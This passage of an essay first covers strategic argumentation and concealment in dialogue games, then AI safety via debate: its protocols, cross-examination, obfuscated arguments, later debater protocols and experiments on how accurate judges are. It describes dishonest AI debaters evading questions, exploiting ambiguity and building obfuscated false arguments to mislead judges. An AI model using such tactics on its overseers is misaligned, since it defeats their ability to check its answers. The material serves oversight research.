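Each argument attacks the one above it. The council uses the grounded extension, the cautious standard described earlier, to decide which arguments to accept.

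| What Ana puts forward | What the council accepts | Does her claim succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and E | E and B | No |
| A only | C and A | Yes |

Ana tells no lie in the second case. Ruiz did call the bridge safe. The councillor made an honest mistake about the diver's report, and Ana wins by not correcting it.

The order of moves can matter as much as their content. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) repeats a dialogue in which an accuser tells a murder suspect that the police found the suspect's identity card near the scene. The suspect says that someone had stolen the card. The accuser then says that only the suspect was nearby, and the suspect claims to have been at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so the alibi lets the accuser attack the theft story, which was impossible before. If the accuser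 had asked about the alibi first, a careful suspect would never have mentioned a theft.

Ben can also save his best objection for the last minute of the meeting, when Ana has no time to reply.

### Choosing a winning move

In the game that Governatori and colleagues study, each player has private rules of the form "if this, then presumably that". Both players know the basic facts, the priorities between rules, and a common stock of rules. The proponent has to establish a statement, and the opponent its denial. At each turn, a player adds some private rules to the common stock, which must then support that player's conclusion. The other player can then use those rules too. A player who has no such move passes and loses.

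Because a player's rules can help the other side, saying little is sometimes best. Suppose Ana can argue from Ruiz's report that the bridge is safe. Both players know that scaffolding stood around one of the piers last autumn, but only Ana knows that the builder was reinforcing the pier. If she offered this as a second reason to think the bridge is safe, Ben could reply that a pier that needed reinforcing must have been weak and may not have survived the flood in April. If she sticks to Ruiz's report, he cannot begin that argument.

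In another of the paper's examples, a player loses with the short case but wins by presenting the full set of rules. Ana would be in that position if Ben could already argue that the flood had scoured the riverbed, and she needed to add that the bed is solid rock. So neither saying as little as possible nor saying everything reliably wins.

Governatori and colleagues analyse whether, given the common stock, some selection of a player's private rules would establish the player's conclusion in the current turn. With 10 private rules there are 1,024 possible selections, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

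Governatori and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for all the others. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

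In their proof, Governatori and colleagues first show that a selection of rules is quick to check, because the time it takes to work out what follows from a set of rules grows only in proportion to the size of the set. They then translate a problem known to be NP-complete into a problem about choosing a move. The original problem is whether an agent whose intentions stop it from meeting an obligation could meet the obligation by dropping some of those intentions, while keeping all its other obligations. In the translation, each of these intentions becomes a rule that the player may use or leave out. The translation is quick, so a quick way to choose moves would also solve the original problem quickly.

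Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, proves the same result for games in which players put forward whole arguments and the grounded extension determines who is ahead. This proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

Suppose Ana has to answer a long list of objections by calling witnesses. Each witness can answer some of the objections, but the witnesses come in pairs who contradict each other, and if she calls both members of a pair, neither one's word counts. She needs to choose witnesses who together answer every objection. Each pair corresponds to a variable that must be either true or false, and each objection corresponds to a part of the formula that must be true.

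### Why the difficulty is weak protection

Maher suggests that this kind of difficulty could discourage cheating. The idea comes from research on elections, where a way to manipulate the vote can be very hard to compute. If a player has secretly learned all the other side's arguments, finding a strategy that is certain to win is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. If two players secretly agree on the winner, staging a convincing contest is a problem of intermediate difficulty. Both problems are harder than choosing a move in an honest game, and Maher calls this a "potential barrier" to corruption.

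This difficulty is a low barrier, because the results concern the worst cases and imply only that no known method is quick for every possible dispute. Ana has just one dispute to win, and with two arguments she can try every selection in her head. Larger disputes may also be easy if most of the arguments have little to do with each other.

She also doesn't need a strategy that is certain to win. A skilled player only has to choose better than the opponent most of the time, and a rule of thumb such as "never mention anything the other side could build on" may be enough. If she finds out that Ben has never seen the date on the diver's report, she knows not to mention it, without calculating anything.

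The difficulty affects honest players too. If the right selection of arguments is hard to find, Ben may miss the one that would show the council what is wrong with Ana's case.

### Modelling the other party

Ana doesn't know Ben's arguments, but she can guess them using an opponent model, which is a list of the sets of beliefs the other party might have, with a probability for each. Tanja Daub describes planning with such models in a thesis abstract published by Gaggl and Thimm (2016), in *The Second Summer School on Argumentation*.

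For example, suppose Ana has time for only one argument and can cite either Ruiz or a second engineer. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Ben knows something that would defeat the argument from Ruiz, such as the builder's invoice, and a 0.2 chance that he knows something that would defeat the other. By her estimate, she has a 0.4 chance of winning if she cites Ruiz and a 0.8 chance if she cites the second engineer. She can calculate this without considering which engineer is more likely to be right about the bridge.

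Planning a whole dialogue this way is much harder. Daub reported in 2016 that existing methods could handle only about 10 arguments, while a simpler method that fixes all the persuader's moves in advance could handle up to 15.

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a program that models what a user cares about as well as what the user believes. In one example, a hospital fundraiser stops someone who is probably a professor. This person would believe both that the hospital funds cancer research and that it buys equipment for deaf people, but is likely to care more about research, so the fundraiser mentions the research.

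Hadoux and colleagues' program argued about the £9,000 tuition fee at UK universities. To build the models, they divided 146 arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate how much they believed each argument in a group. At least 40 people per group said which concerns each argument touched on, such as fairness or student finances. Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance and answered questions about their personality and background. The program used these answers to predict how a new user would rank the concerns.

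Before each move, the program simulates 1,000 ways the dialogue might continue, using the model to guess the user's replies. It then chooses the move with the best expected effect on the user's belief in the program's claim, taking the user's concerns into account. Users reply by ticking counter-arguments on a menu or indicating that none applies.

Hadoux and colleagues recruited 261 people for the experiment. They removed some submissions because of technical problems, which left 126 people who had talked to the strategic program and 119 who had talked to a version that picked its counter-arguments at random. Everyone rated their view of the fee on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the dialogue.

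The strategic program produced a statistically significant change of view in most of the types of dialogue where a test was possible, while the random version did so in none. But Hadoux and colleagues describe the differences between the two as "rather modest", and a significant change with one program but not the other does not establish that the programs differ significantly.

It is also unclear how much the modelling contributed. The strategic program left at least one of the user's arguments unanswered in 3 of its 126 dialogues, compared with 23 of 119 for the random version, so some of its advantage may have come from answering what people said rather than from the modelling.

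The program always argued against the user's initial view. It defended the fee in 100 of the 126 strategic dialogues and argued for abolishing it in the other 26. Hadoux and colleagues left out Dung's standards for accepting arguments because they wanted to predict how people would react, not to decide whether people ought to be convinced. So the program's success with a user is no evidence about whether the fee should be kept, although the arguments it used may contain some.

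### Rules that reward disclosure

In economics, mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested people will behave as the designer wants. Rahwan and Larson (2008) applied it to argument in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. In their procedure, all players submit arguments at the same time, and the judge accepts those in the grounded extension of everything submitted. They assume that a verifier catches any player who makes arguments up, much as the law punishes perjury. Players can still hide arguments, which they call "almost impossible to detect in practice". The procedure is strategy-proof if no player can do better by hiding arguments, whatever the others submit.

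Whether it is strategy-proof depends on what the parties want. Rahwan and Larson first assumed that each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever an argument fails. They proved that hiding arguments cannot help if no party has an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of its own. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks. Ana's E attacks C, which attacks B, which attacks A, so E indirectly attacks A in three steps.

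Rahwan and Larson present this condition as necessary too, but the footbridge seems to be an exception. If Ana only cares how many of her arguments are accepted, she gains nothing by hiding E, because the council accepts exactly one either way. Hiding E would help her if B also defeated another of her arguments, since she would then get two accepted instead of one.

The later paper with Tohmé is about parties who, like Ana, care about a single claim. Hiding arguments cannot help such a party if none of its own arguments attacks that claim, directly or through a chain of arguments that anyone might put forward. Ana does not meet this condition because of E. This time Rahwan and colleagues point out that the condition is not necessary. If Ana also had notes from a second visit showing that Ruiz did examine the foundations, those notes would defeat B, and her claim would stand even if she disclosed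 the date of the diver's report.

Without the verifier, parties can also invent arguments. The paper then adds a second condition, that each party already has every argument that would defend its claim, for example by attacking an argument against it. The footbridge example also fails this condition, because the councillor's argument C defends Ana's claim and Ana doesn't have it. In most real disputes, some made-up fact would help a party.

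Maher calls these "very constraining conditions", and that seems right. The condition on hiding protects the council when Ana knows nothing that counts against her own claim, even in combination with what others know, but then she has little to hide. She gains a reason to keep quiet when she learns something that does count against it, which is also when the council most needs to hear from her.

If a procedure in which everyone simply submits what they know cannot guarantee the verdict that full disclosure would produce, then no other set of rules can, including one that adds turns and replies. This follows from a general result called the revelation principle, and it holds as long as the parties care only about which arguments the judge accepts and nobody can check what they are holding back.

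### Two disputes with the same transcript

Two towns could have the same dispute about the same kind of footbridge. In the first town, Ruiz read the diver's report before signing. In the second, the report is dated a week after Ruiz signed, and only Ana knows this. The transcripts could be identical, with every move legal and Ana ahead at the end, even though her argument is good only in the first town.

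No rule applied only to the transcript can distinguish the two towns. If the parties obeyed the rules, the council knows that they took turns, defended their assertions when challenged and stuck to what they had conceded, but not whether they disclosed what mattered.

An opponent helps only with facts they know or can find out. Ben would have mentioned the date if he had seen it. The council should therefore worry most about facts that only one party knows and would rather not share. It can ask Ana whether she knows any reason to doubt that Ruiz had read the diver's report. She then has to reveal the date, evade the question, or lie, and lying would be risky because the date is printed on the report. The council could also ask for a copy of the report and compare the dates itself.

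## AI debate as a dialogue game with a judge

Ana could hide the date of the diver's report because Ben had never seen it. AI debate makes that kind of concealment harder because both debaters can be copies of the same AI system, so each probably knows most of what the other knows. The judge knows less than either debater.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the protocol as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. It has five steps:

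1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

The judge needs an instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." People who use the trained system can stop after step 2, since the debates are only for training it to give good answers. Irving and colleagues would let another model, trained on human verdicts, judge most of the debates because human judges are slow.

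"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on holiday as its main example. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one debater sees nothing more to say that would make a difference and resigns, even if the judge feels sure before then.

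### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They expect it to hold because a liar has to defend whichever part of the story the opponent attacks, and the opponent needs to find only one bad part.

Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. But then there would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too, so the liar needs another story, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel that the honest player can reveal.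 They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play.

Their mathematical version uses prime numbers. In a small example, Ana claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her 26 between the two halves of the range. If she correctly says 15 for the first half, she has to say 11 for the second, which contains only 10. Ben picks the second half, and she splits it again. After seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and notice that 99 is 9 × 11. For the primes up to a million, it would take about twenty splits.

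Ben has to pick the wrong half every time, though, and to do that he must know how many primes each half contains.

### What the comparison with PSPACE does and does not show

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that have a fast solution. If one debater supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, since their solutions are quick to check. Each further reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle. When the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A novice could judge a debate about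 this by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

The theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE there is some fast judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer, but not that a town council is such a judge. People tend to reject arguments whose conclusions they already disbelieve, so the council may reject a premise of Ben's refutation that both debaters accept. A long debate about a mathematical proof might end in one small inference full of terms the judge doesn't know, and Irving and colleagues admit that readers will feel uneasy about asking a layperson to check it. Many decisions also require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack part of the summary, which works well if the considerations simply add up but may not otherwise.

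The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and experiments testing whether real judges do well have had mixed results.

### AI debate compared with a persuasion dialogue

| Part | Persuasion dialogue | AI debate in its 2018 form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted moves | Claims, challenges, reasons, concessions and retractions, each with its own legal replies | Any short statement, in turn |
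| Commitments | A public store for each party | The opening answer, and whatever the judge remembers of the transcript |
| Burden of proof | A party who asserts something must defend it on request or retract it | No rule, though the judge may hold a missing answer against a debater |
| Concession | Gives the other party a premise, or settles the dispute | Lets the judge treat a point as agreed; resigning loses the debate |
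| End | One party gives in, or the parties run out of turns | One debater resigns, or they reach the limit |
| Winner | Ana if Ben concedes her claim, Ben if she retracts it | Whichever debater the judge prefers |

The last row makes AI debate a forensic debate in Walton's sense, so Ana doesn't need to convince Ben. Walton's worry about such debates applies too, since training that rewards winning could teach a system merely to appear to have the better argument. Irving and colleagues reply that their debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody has to defend a falsehood, and that the judge can punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them. They hope that with the strongest play, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They also warn that if the reward depends only on who wins, a losing debater might gamble on a misleading argument, just as a Go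 player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. The gamble would be less attractive if the judge gave scores instead of naming a winner.

The 2018 protocol enforces only one of the commitments in a persuasion dialogue, the opening answer. An experiment by Irving and colleagues with a computer judge suggests that even this one matters a great deal. The judge had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and an honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels to it. With six pixels revealed in total, the honest program won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during the game. With four pixels, the honest program won 85.2% and 59.7%, respectively.

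The rules leave the burden of proof almost entirely to the judge. If Ben asks what Ruiz examined and Ana talks about the school instead, she breaks no rule. Irving and colleagues do, however, want to place a burden on a debater who claims a question is too hard to answer, because otherwise either side could always plead ignorance.

Irving and colleagues are stricter than Prakken about replacing a failed argument or answer. In his games, Ana can go back to an earlier challenge and cite a second engineer after her argument from Ruiz has failed. In AI debate, a debater who abandons Alaska and says "Wait, no... Hawaii!" has lost. This rule keeps the debate short, since the judge sees only one line out of an enormous number of possible arguments and replies. The rule would be unfair to people, who learn from each other as they talk, but Irving and colleagues assume fully trained debaters who open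 with their best argument.

In Prakken's games, the winner could also depend on when the exchange stopped. Irving and colleagues propose testing for this in AI debate by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

### Evasion, ambiguity and cross-examination

A team at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people as debaters and judges. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that free-text debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

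The dishonest debater often avoided answering questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether a result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. A rule that a debater must give a reason for a claim or retract it when the opponent asks "why?" prevents this kind of evasion, but the 2018 protocol has no such rule.

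The team's new rules look much more like a dialogue game. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever loses that round loses the whole debate, so a debater who challenges an objection risks losing the debate over it. The judge decides only the last, narrow disagreement. If the debaters stop because no challenged objection remains, the judge must presume that no other obvious objection was worth accepting. Prakken's main theorem similarly required that the players had put forward every counter-argument available to them. Barnes and colleagues turn this condition into an instruction to the judge, which is reasonable only if the debaters are good at finding objections.

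Ambiguity was harder to handle. Ana could offer two premises: Ruiz inspected the bridge and found nothing wrong, and an engineer who inspects a bridge finds any serious fault. If Ben attacks the first, she says "inspected" means walking the deck, which Ruiz did. If he attacks the second, she says it means examining every part. Each reply succeeds because the debate follows only the premise Ben attacked. Asking her to define the word may not be enough, since a debater has only a few hundred characters and the definition may contain other vague words.

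Barnes and colleagues therefore let debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other. When Ana makes her statement, the system saves a copy of her. Ben can later ask the copy whether "inspected" covers the foundations. The copy doesn't know which premise he has attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers yes, the first premise is false, and if it answers no, the second has no support. If Ana later contradicts the copy, Ben can show the judge both answers. Nobody can copy a person, so in the human debates the team approximated this with pairs of teammates.

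In the mathematical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to write down and check. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice.

A commitment store would have helped Ben less than a saved copy of Ana. The store records that she said "Ruiz inspected the bridge", but she can keep to those words while changing what she means by them. The copy can answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. It is closer to Walton and Krabbe's dark-side commitments, the unspoken convictions that no referee could inspect. But the copy can also lie if it does so consistently, so cross-examination shows what Ana's position was but not whether she believed it. To expose deliberate lies, Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations,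 the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make such lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute before the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that these rules don't solve, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones.

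Suppose Ana and Ben are debating whether a footbridge with 1,024 welds is safe. Ana argues that it is safe because every weld is sound, and she lists them all. The bridge sagged in a load test, so both debaters know that one weld has failed, but not which one. If Ben questions a weld at random, there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that Ana's claim about it is true. He can cite the load test instead, but Ana can reply that the analysis of the test is also long and must contain a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where either. The judge is left with two complicated arguments and a vague objection to each.

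Such arguments are easy to make. To defend a false claim F, Ana picks a statement A that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both A and "if A then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first is false, and logicians count the second as true. Exactly one assertion is false either way, but Ben can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. With suitable choices, Ana can split each assertion in two again, and after ten rounds in all she has 1,024 assertions with one error among them.

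Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. A fast test shows that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. An opponent who knew which statement to attack would have made much progress towards breaking a well-known code. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that the test is far easier to check than the search for factors. But they believe that one can construct less obvious cases for every physics question they studied.

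Critical questions don't help much here, because they test one step at a time. Ben can ask who inspected each weld and how, and nearly every answer will be good. Ana's argument would even look excellent under the rule that a conclusion is as plausible as its weakest link, since each step has a probability of about 0.999. Yet both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A judge who relies on the steps alone has to notice tiny differences in confidence to catch the error. In an honest argument that Barnes and Christiano expanded, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side, which they think is probably too much to ask.

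Ben's failure to find a flaw doesn't help either. Concluding from it that there is no flaw is an argument from ignorance, which is strong when Ana's argument is short and weak when it is obfuscated, and the judge may be unable to tell which kind this is. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make the conclusion false.

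### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Later protocols give up part of what the 2018 theorem covered in exchange for guarantees about debaters who can't compute everything.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can always succeed in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps against about a thousand trillion. The result also covers AI systems that act partly at random, which the 2018 protocol could not handle well. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. Ana would have to document every weld in advance, and Ben could then read the documents and point to the bad weld. The main assumption is that such an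 argument exists and is short enough to write down, which excludes many of the problems that made debate attractive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking an argument into parts without writing it all out. Ana, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims. Ben, the estimator, gives a probability for each, but doesn't have to find the false one. Ana then chooses which subclaim the debate will pursue and says whether Ben's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and Ana is rewarded in proportion to Ben's error if she got its direction right. Earlier rounds offer similar rewards for spotting that his probabilities are inconsistent.

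If Ana offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which, Ben can give each a probability of 0.9 and still hold that they are not all true. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his probability is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, his next probability will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

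But Ben could give the same ten probabilities if all of Ana's subclaims were true, so an honest Ana would earn little too. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can tolerate small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because when one subclaim chosen at random is false, each has a 0.1 chance of being the false one but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. If a conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two-thirds of the studies support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

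The guarantee has two parts. If Ana is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Ben does, where d measures how many rounds the debate goes down. If she is dishonest, Ben can keep her average reward to at most

pr(her answer is right) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that he can reduce by computing more. This second part doesn't need stability. When stability fails, true arguments may lose but false ones still don't win, which is the safer way round. Ben's effort is comparable to Ana's as long as the number of subclaims per round stays small, because it grows exponentially with that number.

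The 2025 version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. The guarantee against dishonesty still holds only on average over many questions, and Ben's winning strategy depends on Ana's.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limitations with a simpler protocol. Ana divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Ben then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to pursue. For example, Ana may say that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Ben can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of choosing a false one, without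 knowing anything about the papers. If she says that 50 of the 99 support the method, a single error could overturn her conclusion, so Ben objects and wins.

With three such levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time, and a human would judge one claim at the end of each run. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, nearly a million. The guarantee now holds for every question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The main assumption is still that the honest side can find a stable argument.

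Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions can do much better. The number of judgements must be at least proportional to ρ^d, with ρ and d taken from the best available way of dividing the claim. If Ana divides 1,024 welds in half ten times and needs every weld to be sound, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so ρ^d is 1,024. If there is no better argument, debate saves the judge essentially no work compared with inspecting every weld.

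### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step was challenged, then checks its result against its two inputs. If there are s steps, naming one takes log₂ s bits and checking it takes 3 more. They call this cross-examination too, although nobody questions an earlier copy of a debater.

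They prove that a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's size is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. For a million-bit question, they estimate around 20 queries, which is close to the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit. The actual number depends on the length of the final check. If the check takes a trillion steps, the formula gives about 43 queries.

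The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Ben always knows which step is wrong. Without that power, he doesn't know which step is wrong in an obfuscated argument, and the judge uses the 20 queries on a step that is probably fine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem. The result also requires the judge to follow a fixed procedure that both debaters know. One bit is also a poor measure of human effort, since a councillor may need to read several pages to answer one yes-or-no question about a pier.

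### What the protocols and argumentation theory lack

The guarantees concern debaters who already play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that an honest winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They study debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, debaters who would learn after d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts.

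That gives some support to the older picture of a persuasion dialogue, in which Ben has to answer helpfully and van Laar and Krabbe want him to explain his doubts. AI debate leaves out this duty to cooperate, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a variant that allows the critic to agree with the other side.

The protocols also have no counterpart to a presumptive argument with open-ended exceptions. In the two that rely on stability, the debaters start from an agreed rule for combining subclaims, and correct answers to all the subclaims always give the correct conclusion. Ana's argument from Ruiz's report has no such guarantee, because an April flood can make it worthless even if every premise is true. Ben could object to how she divided the claim, but the mathematics assumes that people can easily recognise a good division. Unlike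 Carneades, the protocols don't distinguish between premises that Ana must prove and exceptions that Ben must prove. They treat both "Ruiz examined the piers" and "Ruiz has never taken a bribe" as subclaims, and Ben can pick either one without evidence.

Once a debate has narrowed to a claim such as "Ruiz is a reliable witness", the protocols leave the council to judge it unaided. Critical questions were designed for that task. They would also partly open the black box, which Li and colleagues think is necessary for further progress. Nobody has shown, though, that critical questions would reduce the number of judgements needed.

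Argumentation theory largely leaves out how hard it is to find a flaw. Dung's calculation and Prakken's theorem both assume that someone has already found every attack. Governatori and colleagues proved that choosing a move can be very hard, but they did not offer a rule for judging a dispute in which neither side can find the decisive move. The stability condition is such a rule. It could also serve as a critical question for any argument with many premises: how many of them could be false before the conclusion fails? The council would want to ask this about the 1,024 welds, but the lists of critical questions discussed earlier don't include it.

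## Whether judges of AI debates reach the right answer

The guarantees for AI debate depend on a judge who rules correctly on whatever claim remains at the end. Experimenters can test real judges by choosing questions whose answers they know and counting how often the judge picks the right answer. They can also repeat the test with more persuasive debaters. Extra skill on both sides should do no harm, and may help, if judges follow the better-supported answer, but a skilful liar should win often if they follow the better performer.

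### Debate and consultancy

In the usual experiment, each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the experimenters assign one to each debater. This differs from the 2018 protocol, in which nobody had to defend a false answer. The judge is a person or an AI system that knows less than the debaters.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

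Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because few people would use an assistant that was wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, so they also had judges answer without help and ran versions in which the AI system chose its own answer. A consultant that chose the wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one that chose the right answer. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones.

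### Results from 2022 to 2024

The early results were uneven. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, with members of a university debating team among the debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters: human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, and AI judges scored 76% and 54%. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they ran, but often gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. *Training Language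 Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

### Why the hidden text mattered

Most of the positive results came from one kind of task, in which the debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and argued over a question about it. Debaters could quote short passages, and software marked the genuine quotations. In the footbridge example, this would be like Ana and Ben reading the town council sentences from a diver's report that the council could not read itself, while a clerk confirmed the wording.

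Michael and colleagues looked at why judges went wrong and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate is very useful here because the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. The most common fault in the failed debates, at 46%, was that the honest debater did not use the story well, while rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. Each setting had about 25 failures, so 8% is two cases.

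Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of persuasiveness. For each turn, they generated up to 16 drafts and had another model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate when this method made both debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when it was applied to consultants, who argue without an opponent.

That is the best evidence from this period that judges followed the better-supported answer, but the result depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The models may also have been bad at deceiving judges. Judges who questioned GPT-4 as a consultant were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

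The hidden text also limits what the results show. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate did not do better than letting the judge read the text, so it may have helped mainly by giving the judge missing evidence. People overseeing an AI system that reasons better than they do are closer to the position of a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

### People who changed their minds

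*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and hid no text. The statements covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Each false statement fitted a broader false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government paid for research and then gave up.

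Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In all, 507 people took part across five experiments, and roughly half of them held the broader false belief at the start. The two experiments that compare most directly came out as follows, with percentages converted to numbers of people:

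| | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right beforehand | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Right afterwards | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

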